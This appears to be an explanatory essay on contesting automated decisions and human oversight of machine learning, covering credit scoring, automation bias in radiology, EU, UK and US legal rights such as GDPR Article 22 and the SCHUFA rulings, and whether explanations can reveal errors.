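# Contesting automated decisions and overseeing machine learning where the stakes are high

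## What does it mean to contest an automated decision, and to oversee one?

Banks, hospitals, welfare offices, courts and employers use software to score people, rank them or make decisions about them. Much of this software uses machine learning, which means it works from patterns in the records of past cases instead of rules that a programmer wrote. It makes mistakes, and two groups of people are well placed to catch them. People affected by a decision can challenge it, which is called contestation. The people who run the system can watch it, check its results, and correct or stop it, which is called human oversight.

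A bank might turn down a woman's loan application after its credit model gives her a low score. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) quote the legal scholar Michael Veale on the difficulties she would face. She cannot easily find out whether someone entered her data wrongly, or what would improve her chances next time. It is even harder for her to prove that the system discriminates illegally by race, sex or age.

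In the second case, a radiologist reads mammograms with a model's suggested rating on the screen, and the suggestion is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment of this kind by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, which the researchers had only simulated. Even the very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

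The loan applicant is a decision subject, the person a decision is about. So is the patient behind each mammogram, though she may never learn that a model was used to read it. The bank and the hospital are deployers, which use a system to make or support decisions. The radiologist is a reviewer, someone inside the deployer who checks a model's output and may change it. The developer, which built the model, is often a different company, and that can matter a good deal. When Houston teachers challenged the loss of their contracts over algorithmic performance scores, the company that made the system claimed its equations and source code as trade secrets, according to Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the ‘decisions’?* (2021). Outsiders include auditors, regulators, ombudsmen, courts and the advocacy groups that help people complain.

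### From a score to a decision

A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, but cannot observe this on the day of the application. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) set out the steps of the lending decision in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. The lender has a record x̃ of the applicant's features, such as age, salary and debts, and the record may contain errors. The model p̂ uses the record to estimate the probability of repayment, p̂(x̃). The lender picks a threshold τ between 0 and 1 and approves the loan if p̂(x̃) > τ.

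Suppose the threshold τ is 0.90. An applicant with an estimate of 0.91 gets the loan and one with 0.89 does not, although their estimates are nearly the same. The lender chooses τ, and a higher threshold turns away more people who would have repaid, while a lower one lets in more who will default. Freiesleben and colleagues treat this as an ethical choice, which seems right, since a bank cannot work out from repayment data how many good customers it is acceptable to refuse. Scoring rules also differ. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) points out that one rule may favour applicants with families or use their zip codes while another does neither, so whether a person gets a loan can depend on which rule the lender uses.

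Human involvement after the model produces a score also varies. A bank may send a refusal without anyone there reading the file, or a person may weigh the model's output along with everything else. Between these extremes, a loan officer may formally have the last word but in practice approve whatever the model recommends. The degree of human involvement has legal consequences because European data protection law gives people particular rights over solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement. In the courts, most development has gone into tools that support human decision-makers. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) gives the examples of OLGA, which sorts and searches cases for German judges, and OxRec, which estimates the risk that inmates in Sweden will reoffend.

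Giving a human the final say does not make a decision easier to challenge. Huang and Grote (2026) note in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that a human reviewer can misuse a good prediction or use discretion to make up for a bad one. The decision subject then has to find out both what the model predicted and what the reviewer did with the prediction.

### Contestation, recourse, override and audit

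Suppose the bank tells the applicant that it would have approved the loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. She might seek recourse by finding better-paid work and applying again, which changes her own circumstances and accepts that the first decision was correct. Or she might reply that the bank has her income wrong, or that she would have repaid the loan on what she earns now. This is contestation, which means claiming that the decision, its data, its model or the use of the model is wrong.

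According to Freiesleben and colleagues, successful recourse changes both the decision and the fact it concerns, since the applicant becomes someone who will repay, while successful contestation changes only the decision, so that it matches what was already true. Huang and Grote add that recourse is cooperative but contestation is adversarial, because a deployer that admits an error risks lost trust and legal claims, and may prefer that the applicant never finds the error.

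Information that helps a person seek recourse is often useless for contesting a decision, and vice versa. Good recourse advice names things she can change, such as her savings, whereas evidence of discrimination tends to concern things she can't, such as her race or age. If a bank answers every complaint with tips on improving one's finances, the applicant has to do the work even when the bank made the mistake.

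The $5,000 sentence is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change in the inputs that would have changed the model's decision. A feature attribution gives each input a weight for its contribution to the output, such as a large negative weight for existing debt. A rule-based explanation lists a few conditions, and similar cases that meet them almost always get the same decision.

An override is a reviewer's decision not to follow the model's output, as when a radiologist rates a mammogram by her own judgement. The patient need not complain, or even know. Overrides can be mistaken, and the person the decision is about might have reason to contest one.

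Auditors look at how a model performs over many cases. Huang and Grote place this work under "justification", the question of whether anyone should use the model at all for a given population. They do not expect laypeople to answer it. Experts produce the evidence by validating and monitoring the model, and the public is entitled to assurance that they have done so. In contestation, the burden of finding the error shifts to the person subject to the decision. Her complaint may still be valid if the model passes an audit, since a model can perform equally well across demographic groups and still turn down one applicant because of her race.

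Authors differ on how much contestability should cover. Huang and Grote limit it to information that a lay decision subject can use as a basis for demanding that the deployer revoke a decision. The information need only show a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) describes a continuing process in which users interact with a system, challenge its decisions and obtain revised ones. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, treats contestability as a property of systems that stay open to human intervention throughout their life cycles, which brings in reviewers and designers as well. The narrow notion is more useful for working out what the bank should tell the applicant, while the wide one suits people who design systems, since much of their work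 comes before anyone applies.

### What a person can contest

The data are the easiest part of an automated decision to contest. Freiesleben and colleagues mention credit histories with redundant entries and court records that belong to someone else with the same name. If the applicant can show that her record is wrong, and the model approves her once the bank corrects it, the bank can hardly defend the refusal without casting doubt on its own model.

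A model's output may be wrong about a person even when the data are right, because the output is a probability. A student whose exam answers look machine-written may have written every word herself, and may have evidence the model never received.

Other challenges concern the model. An applicant might argue that it uses a feature it should not, that its developer trained it on skewed records, or that another, equally accurate model would have approved them. Researchers call this last situation predictive multiplicity. In the Australian consultation that Lyons and colleagues studied, several respondents wanted people to be able to challenge an algorithm's features, training data and decision rules. Some also doubted that individuals could do so in practice, because many systems are complex and opaque.

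Somebody chose the rule behind the model. A student might admit to using a chatbot in an exam and argue that schools should not penalise it. She might also object that her school's threshold for an accusation catches too many innocent people. A more accurate model would not address the first complaint and would only partly address the second.

Finally, people can contest the use of a system altogether. Australia's scheme for recovering welfare debts, now known as robodebt, shows how different this can be from challenging a single output. For four years, an automated system matched welfare payments against tax returns and raised debts, and the letters pressed recipients to prove that they owed nothing. Lyons and colleagues recount that people who went to the appeals tribunal got debts overturned for reasons that applied to the whole system, but the system kept running. The government conceded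 that the scheme was unlawful only after a class action. Many people who received debt notices never contested them.

### Automation bias

The radiologist seems better placed than the loan applicant because she has the image in front of her and the training and authority to disagree. But her position is weakened by automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output against other evidence or to miss what it did not flag. Researchers first described this bias in aviation. In the formal definition that *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, takes from Mosier and colleagues, following a wrong output is a commission error, and failing to notice a problem because the system did not detect it is an omission error. A related term, overreliance, means following a model's output when it is wrong, whatever the reason.

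Readers in Dratsch's study followed wrong suggestions, which is an error of commission. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, a legal article, describes errors of omission in a study where mammogram readers failed to act on irregularities that the computer had missed. When images were ambiguous, they took the absence of a prompt as reassurance that they did not need to call the patient back.

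*MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating AI in clinical decisions, attributes this to clinicians treating a missing alert as evidence of safety. The inference is partly justified, since a clean result from a detector that catches nearly every tumour does make a tumour less likely. But clinicians may draw it without knowing how often the system misses, or how well it works for patients like the one in front of them. They also draw it more strongly the more they trust the system, so a good track record can make the remaining misses harder to catch.

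Contestation also does little about omission errors, because a patient who hears that her scan is clear has no reason to appeal. People contest mistakes that visibly hurt them, such as a wrongly refused loan. The reviewer has to catch a missed tumour, or an auditor has to find it later by comparing readings with what happened to the patients.

### Why have a right to contest?

Recent proposals in the United States have focused on governing AI systems as a whole, mostly before anyone uses them. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that individuals should also have a right to contest AI decisions. They model this right on due process, the American constitutional principle that the state must give people notice and a hearing before depriving them of something important. They sort possible schemes along two axes, one from rules to standards and the other from emphasising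 procedure to establishing substantive rights. A fixed deadline for a reply is a rule, while the duty to take "suitable measures" in the European Union's data protection regulation is a standard.

The most obvious reason for a right to contest automated decisions is accuracy. People subject to a decision know things about themselves that the deployer does not, and some of those things show that the deployer has made a mistake. A second reason is dignity. Metikoš and van Domselaar distinguish contestation's value in correcting errors from its value in respecting a person, whether as a rational agent or as someone in relationships with others. They count Kaminski and Urban among the writers who think contestation is worth protecting even when it does not change the result.

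Legitimacy depends on what the public believes. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people do not accept power merely because it performs well. If they cannot tell why a system acted, even its accurate results look arbitrary to them, so they need reasons they can follow and a credible review. The argument from accountability is more practical, because an appeal forces someone to answer for a decision. CISAC's *Challenging the Machine* points out that an appeal against a government system may also reveal a fault that affects many other people.

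A serious objection to relying on appeals is that the uncorrected mistakes may fall disproportionately on disadvantaged groups. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of families unhappy with a predicted exam result. Those with money and know-how are more likely to appeal, and there is no reason to think that they will appeal a representative sample of the errors. The essay proposes mandatory audits instead.

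This is a strong argument about accuracy, but it has less force against the argument from dignity, because the applicant whom the bank misjudged has a grievance even if the model is accurate on average. Uneven access still weakens the argument from dignity, though. If a hearing is a form of respect, a process that mostly confident and well-off people use distributes that respect unevenly. Kaminski and Urban want both individual rights and systemic rules, which addresses part of the problem, as long as neither becomes an excuse for neglecting the other. Individual rights have sometimes become such an excuse, and Lyons and colleagues cite the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, on governments that have pointed to their appeals processes to resist reform.

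People who favour contestability disagree about whether it is a principle in its own right. In a 2019 discussion paper, the Australian government included it among eight voluntary principles for AI, describing it as an efficient process for challenging "the use or output of the algorithm". Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 of the submissions sent in response. Many accepted it as a separate principle, and a couple called it a fundamental democratic right. Others saw it as part of something larger, such as fairness or accountability. The Australian Academy of Science and the Australian National University held that contestability matters only to the extent that it contributes to accountability. The Gradient Institute, a research body, described it as an opportunity for people to exercise their autonomy, and warned that some have less time, money or knowledge to use it.

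Lyons and colleagues see a practical reason to treat contestability as a separate principle, which would be harder to skip. If it only serves transparency, a deployer can publish an explanation and treat the appeal as optional. Their evidence comes mostly from academics and companies, though, and includes little about what decision subjects themselves would choose.

Most of the submissions envisaged contesting automated decisions through the procedures that already exist for human ones, such as internal complaints, ombudsmen and courts, and several insisted on a human reviewer. Lyons and colleagues ask what that person would review. She might check only the input data or decide the whole case afresh, and someone has to settle whether she may rely on the information used in the first decision. A loan officer who can see the original score while hearing the appeal is in much the same position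 as the radiologist.

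## What can a person affected by an automated decision demand by law?

The most developed set of rights is in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Suppose the woman whose loan application failed lives in Germany. She has little more than the bank's refusal, and she wants to know why it turned her down and whether she can get the decision changed.

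### Notice and access

Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR oblige organisations to tell people how they use personal data. Article 13 covers data collected from the person herself, such as the income on her application form, and the bank must inform her when it collects them. Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as a credit bureau's file, and generally gives the bank up to a month to inform her. An organisation that makes solely automated decisions with serious effects must say that it does so, give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences. At this stage the bank can only describe how it treats applicants in general, and she may well not have read that description if it was in a privacy policy.

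Article 15 is more useful to her because she can invoke it after the refusal. She can ask the bank and the credit bureau for a copy of the data they hold about her, where they got it and who has received it. She doesn't have to give a reason, the first copy is free, and they must answer within a month, or three if the request is complicated. If the file contains another person's unpaid debt, Article 16 entitles her to a correction, and under Article 19 the bureau normally has to pass the correction on to whoever received the wrong data. A prediction is much harder to correct, because if the bureau put her probability of repaying at 88%, even repaying would not prove that figure wrong.

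Article 15(1)(h) also gives her a right to the "meaningful information about the logic involved" on request. Most of the litigation has been about this clause. The duty covers "at least" solely automated decisions under Article 22, but courts have mostly treated Article 22 as a condition for it. To get an explanation, she usually has to show first that Article 22 covers the decision.

### Human intervention and contestation under Article 22

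Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reads the article as a prohibition, so a bank has to comply even if no applicant complains.

As an exception, an organisation may decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least offer human intervention, let the person express her point of view, and give her a way to contest the decision. The article does not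 list these safeguards for the exception based on national law, but the Court of Justice has held that they are required there too.

Article 22 gives a right to contest a decision but does not specify a deadline for dealing with the challenge, a test for deciding it, who should hear it, or whether the bank must give reasons for standing by its refusal. The right also does not apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision. This gives banks an incentive to add an employee to the process, and courts and regulators have had to work out how much that employee must do for the involvement to count as meaningful.

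Borrowers now have a second route that avoids this problem. Under the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, whose rules member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, a borrower can ask for human intervention whenever the lender's credit assessment involved automated processing. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to comment, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects an application must tell the applicant that it used automated processing and how to contest the result. The directive does not oblige the lender to lend, and it does not cover rejections by landlords or employers.

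### When is a score a decision?

In Germany the score often comes from SCHUFA, a private credit bureau. SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. Opening a current account or taking out a mobile phone contract regularly involves a credit check.

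For years this division of labour left people with nobody to complain to. Hubrig (2026) describes in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* how the bank would point to SCHUFA, and SCHUFA would reply that it had only supplied a probability and that the bank had made the decision.

The Court of Justice ruled on this in December 2023, in case C-634/21. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA for information about her data and for some of it to be deleted. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse took no further action against SCHUFA, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

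Article 22 applies if there is a decision, if it rests solely on automated processing, and if its effects are serious enough. The first condition was the difficult one because SCHUFA itself had not refused anyone a loan. The Court read "decision" broadly, so that it can include calculating a probability. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low. The score is therefore itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

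The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen. This seems to me the most convincing part of the judgment, because it puts the duty to explain on the organisation that can fulfil it.

An applicant will find it hard to prove that the test is met, because she cannot see how the bank used the score. One German court, in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), held that it was not enough that the score might have influenced the third party. Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, complains that most German civil courts kept to their old case law and found new arguments for it. She contrasts Germany with France,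 where private credit bureaus may not collect data on consumers.

An Austrian case of June 2026 (gesetzefinden.at, 2026) involved smaller stakes than a loan. A mail-order company looked up a customer's score in 2019, and its system could automatically refuse payment by invoice or in instalments if a score was too low. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court also tied the right to an explanation to Article 22, and accepted that a score meets the article's test of serious effects if it plays a decisive role in what the third party does.

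### What must an explanation contain?

In February 2025, the Court of Justice addressed what the explanation must contain (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian authorities ordered the bureau to explain the logic involved, and the parties then disputed whether it had told her enough.

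The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation from the bureau of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. A formula or a detailed account of every step in the calculation would not be enough, since she could not be expected to understand either. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her the extent to which different data about her would have changed the result.

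That suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, which may suit recourse better than contestation. A customer who learns that she would have got the contract with one fewer address change still does not know whether address changes should count. The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively express their point of view or challenge a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Whether such explanations expose errors is a separate, empirical question.

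The judgment also limits the use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. Austrian law generally denied access if disclosure would endanger a business secret, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR. A company that wants to keep something back must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see.

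### Germany's SCHUFA rulings of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the country's top civil court, applied these judgments in four cases against SCHUFA. SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the cases went back to the Higher Regional Court in Dresden for a new hearing, but the court's reasons are considerably better for consumers than the result. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) gives the most detailed account and quotes the written reasons at length.

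In 2023 SCHUFA sent each of the four claimants a letter with the data it stored about them and a table of the scores it had passed on to its customers over the previous year. The table included a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults, recent credit applications and the length of the person's credit history. The claimants still did not know how much each type had counted towards the score.

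The judges held that if a score really determined whether a company would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It cannot refuse merely by calling the method a business secret. This goes further than the counterfactual that the Court of Justice thought might be enough, and looks more like a feature attribution for broad groups of inputs. Someone who learns that address data counted heavily against her knows what specifically to complain about.

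The judges also eased the burden of proof for consumers, naming six higher regional courts that had asked too much of them. According to Hubrig, if SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows shortly afterwards, courts are now to presume that the score caused the refusal. Consumers no longer need internal documents from the bank. Hubrig calls this a reversal of the burden of proof, which may be a little strong, since SCHUFA can presumably still rebut the presumption by showing that the bank had another reason.

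SCHUFA won because the Dresden court had not tied the duty to explain closely enough to actual decisions. That court must now check for each score whether a company relied on it. The claimants have to reword two requests that the judges found too vague. The judges also doubted whether the right to an explanation covers the "base score". SCHUFA calculates this score only for consumers, and no bank receives it, so it is hard to see which decision it could have determined.

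Hubrig objects that people must now suffer a disadvantage before they can find out how the system works, which reduces a right of informational self-determination to a tool for limiting damage afterwards. The objection has some force. A tenant who knows she will be flat-hunting in the spring would much rather learn in January that SCHUFA weighs something unfairly, since a landlord will not keep the flat free while she argues. But Article 15(1)(h) refers to automated decisions, and a score that nobody has used is hard to describe as one. The tenant can still ask for her stored data at any time and correct errors in them, but she cannot get an account of the weighting in advance.

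In spring 2026, SCHUFA began moving to a new score that uses twelve criteria and that it advertises as more transparent. The rulings concern letters about the old score, but the judges were interpreting the GDPR, so their reasoning should also apply to the new one.

### Section 37a of the German data protection act

On 20 November 2026, a month after the rulings, Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act came into force. It governs scoring and uses the exception in Article 22 for decisions that national law authorises. It replaces Section 31, about which the Court of Justice had expressed serious doubts in the SCHUFA case. A bureau that meets the conditions of Section 37a can produce decisive scores automatically without relying on consent or on the needs of a contract.

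In the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), Germany's data protection authorities treat § 37a purely as an exception to the prohibition on automated decisions. A credit bureau still needs one of the GDPR's ordinary legal grounds to process the data, and national law may not add new ones.

The section's second and third paragraphs list criteria for scores. Strictly, these criteria govern only automated decisions, but the authorities want companies to consider them in other scoring too. A bureau that relies on its legitimate interests has to weigh those interests against the interests of the person it scores, and the authorities expect that balance to reflect the choices behind the two lists. An applicant could therefore cite the lists even if a loan officer made the final decision, though a court need not agree with the authorities.

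### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 creates another right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from one of the high-risk systems listed in the act's Annex III, which include systems for credit scoring, hiring, education and public benefits. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

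Article 86 fills a gap because it also covers decisions that are not solely automated. The loan officer who looked at the score and then refused the loan would have to explain both the score's role and the refusal. But the article gives no right to correction or human review, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date. This follows from the scope of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July 2026 and postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The new date for systems in Annex III is 2 December 2027, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the uses affected. But that date covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in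 Chapter IX. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that dates the amendments do not address stay the same.

This right may be of little use for now. Under the amended Article 111, the act covers high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the postponed rules begin only if their design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this exempts every credit model in use today from Article 86, and models that don't change significantly will stay exempt after December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Another difficulty is that most of Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk, is also postponed. A court might read Article 111 more narrowly to give the right some effect, but an applicant would be unwise to count on it.

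Chapter III includes a duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them, but this duty does not apply until December 2027. Until then, someone with a valid claim under Article 86 may not know she has one.

### The proposal to change Article 22

The regulation of July 2026 did not change the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed changes to Article 22 in a separate bill, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve. The existing wording was still in force at the end of November 2026, when the Datenschutzkonferenz applied Article 22(1) as a prohibition.

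The bill would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of the conditions under which organisations may make them. The three exceptions would remain, but under the first, a decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. At present, a bank that claims necessity can face the objection that banks used to lend money without automated scoring.

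The Commission says the change would give companies legal certainty about when they may automate decisions, while preserving people's rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, has criticized the wider package as a major rollback of digital protections. The case against this particular change is that an applicant can now object to a bank automating her decision at all, and under the bill she would usually lose that objection. She would then have to challenge the result, using a procedure that Article 22 leaves vague.

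### Britain and the United States

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the country's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions automatically on most legal grounds, and the tight restrictions remain only for sensitive data. But Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant decision made without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers adjust the details by regulation, including what counts as meaningful human involvement.

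American credit law gives applicants rights when they are refused credit, largely regardless of whether a person or a machine made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. It cannot just say that she failed to reach the required score. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to the name of the bureau, the score and the main factors behind it, and a free copy of the report. She can dispute errors in the report, and the bureau must normally investigate within 30 days.

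She doesn't have to ask for an explanation, as the German applicant does, or risk having to argue about whether the score was decisive. But she has no right to have a person review her case, and the reasons she receives are brief, often a few stock phrases such as "insufficient length of employment".

California's privacy agency has adopted broader rules on automated decision-making technology. Businesses already using the technology must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare in which the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A business must give notice before using the technology and, on request, explain how its logic worked and how the business used the output. People can also opt out, unless the business lets them appeal to a qualified human reviewer who has the authority to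 overturn the decision. Some hiring and education decisions are exempt from the opt-out on other grounds. The rules may do little for someone refused a loan, because California's privacy act excludes much of the data covered by federal financial privacy and credit reporting laws.

| Law | Notice | Reasons | Correction | Human review | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | In general terms, usually before the decision | On request, if Article 22 applies | Yes | For permitted solely automated decisions | Regulator, court, compensation |
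| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | Separate duty from December 2027 | On request: the system's role and the decision's main elements | No | No | Complaint to a market surveillance authority |
| UK: Articles 22A to 22D and the rest of the UK GDPR | Information about the decision | On request | Yes | For significant solely automated decisions | Regulator, court, compensation |
| US: federal credit law | Within 30 days of a complete application | Specific principal reasons, sent or on request | Errors in credit reports | No | Regulators, lawsuits for damages |
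| California: automated decision rules | Before use | On request: the logic and the use of the output | Yes, under the general privacy act | Through an appeal, if the business offers one instead of an opt-out | State regulators |

Colorado is missing from the table because its rules are still in draft. The state passed a general AI law in 2024 and postponed it before it took effect. Its current statute is the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act. The Department of Law issued an interim draft of the implementing rules on 6 October 2026, which covers disclosure, correction and reconsideration.

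Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who filed a comment on the draft, shows in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that a person's ability to contest a decision depends on how the explanation is worded. An employer might tell a rejected applicant that it considered "employment information", which gives her nothing to investigate. If it tells her that her record contained four months of relevant experience and that it required twelve, she can check the record, question whether the employer applied the requirement properly, or dispute what it inferred from the number. Thornhill also asks for protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending, and for records, made during the review, of what the human reviewer considered. Colorado has not adopted these proposals. Such records would also help in Europe, where an applicant who obtains human intervention generally cannot tell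 whether the human did more than confirm the score.

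## What evidence shows that a particular decision is wrong?

Suppose the loan applicant obtains both her data and an explanation. The bank tells her that its model estimated her probability of repaying at 0.76, that it lends only above 0.80, and that it would have approved her if she had earned €4,000 more a year. She is sure she would have repaid on her present income. To get the refusal reversed, she needs evidence that the bank cannot dismiss, and it is not clear that anything the bank has told her qualifies.

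### Three decisions about one loan

Freiesleben and colleagues compare the bank's decision on a loan application with two decisions it could have made if it had known more. The outcome y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would default. They call the decision that matches this outcome, d* = y, normatively correct. The bank cannot observe y in advance, so the best it can do is go by p(x), the true probability of repayment among people with her true features x. They call the decision d(x) that grants a loan when p(x) is above the threshold τ epistemically correct. The actual decision, d̂(x̃), depends on the model's estimate p̂ and the features on file, x̃, and either may be wrong.

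A "normatively correct" decision here is one that fits the bank's own aim of lending to people who will repay. Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside whether that aim or the threshold is fair.

A decision can meet one of these standards and fail the other. If 0.76 is exactly the right probability of repayment, the refusal is epistemically correct, even though 76 of every 100 people the bank refuses at this score would have repaid. The bank makes these mistakes knowingly, because a threshold of 0.80 makes sense if it loses about four times as much on a default as on turning away a good customer. The applicant may well be one of the 76, but she cannot prove it in advance, so in practice she will usually have to argue about d(x).

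Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of error, ordered from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest. In the table, z stands for the features of a real or hypothetical person similar to her.

| Level | In symbols | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | d̂(x̃) ≠ d* | She would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x) | People with her true features repay often enough to qualify |
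| Somewhere contestability | d̂(z) ≠ d(z) for some z near x̃ | The model decides wrongly about someone like her |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | p̂(z) ≠ p(z) for some z near x̃ | The model's estimate is off for someone like her, perhaps without changing any decision |

Only the top two levels concern her own case. Nearly every model makes mistakes somewhere, so the bank can admit an error at the lower levels and still stand by its refusal.

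### Why explanations find errors only nearby

The income figure in the bank's letter is a counterfactual explanation, which by itself is not evidence of error. Even a perfect model would refuse people just below the threshold and approve them at some higher income.

Explanations look more promising as evidence of a mistake when they clash with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. The tree refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. People generally expect very similar applications to get the same decision, and if that expectation is right in this case, one of the two decisions must be wrong. The mistake may be refusing the smaller loan or approving the larger one, and a bank could remove the inconsistency by refusing both.

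A toy example shows how the second possibility can arise. Suppose people at point x on a scale from 0 to 1 repay with probability x, and the threshold for a loan is 0.5. A faulty model doubles the probability for everyone below 0.5. Someone at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and a refusal, while someone at 0.26 gets 0.52 and a loan. The model should have refused both. The person at 0.20 has found a real error, but correcting it would not change her refusal.

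LIME, a common method of feature attribution, has a similar limit. It generates many artificial cases close to the applicant's, runs them through the model and fits a linear formula to the results, which gives each feature a weight. For the German Credit applicant, the requested amount got a positive weight, meaning that asking for more money raised the estimated chance of repayment. Most people would expect the opposite. If they are right, and the formula follows the model closely enough for the weight to be meaningful, then some of the model's estimates for similar cases are wrong.

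But a wrong estimate can still fall on the right side of the threshold. For a true probability x above 0.5, the toy model estimates 2 − 2x, so its estimate falls as the true probability rises. Someone at 0.60 gets 0.80, which is too high, but the model approves her, as it should. With LIME, she therefore reaches only the lowest level in the table.

An anchor is a rule-based explanation, such as "the bank's model refuses 95% of nearby applicants who have a recent missed payment and want a loan of more than three years." Suppose that ten years in the same job is enough to justify lending. If more than 5% of nearby applicants meet the anchor's conditions and have also held the same job for ten years, they cannot all be among the anchor's exceptions. The model must therefore be refusing some people it should approve, but this does not yet show that the applicant is one of them.

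Freiesleben and colleagues do not discuss one exception. If she herself has been in the same job for ten years, and the rule about jobs always holds, then the refusal is wrong. But this follows from the rule alone, so the anchor adds nothing. She would also have trouble proving that the rule always holds, since large debts can outweigh a steady job.

All of this depends on the human expectations being correct, and often they are not. For example, a bank may properly treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, even if they are alike in every other way. Someone with a very high income can also be irregularly self-employed and less likely to repay.

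### What counterfactuals can still do

The idea that counterfactuals might help people contest decisions goes back to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, and thought a counterfactual could do all three without disclosing how the model works. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earns £30,000, and that it would have lent to her if she earned £45,000.

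The main argument for using counterfactuals to contest decisions is that they help people find bad data. An organisation may hold tens of thousands of items about a person, and European law did not require it to say which ones mattered. A counterfactual shows the person which items to check. If she reads that the bank refused her because her income was £30,000, but she actually earns £46,000, she has grounds to contest the refusal.

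Huang and Grote reply that a counterfactual exposes an error only if it happens to concern the faulty entry. They imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual about that ratio would expose the mistake, but clerical errors are more or less random, so nothing guarantees that she will get that counterfactual. It would be simpler for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is correct. In the loan case, a counterfactual about income would never lead the applicant to a false entry about a missed payment.

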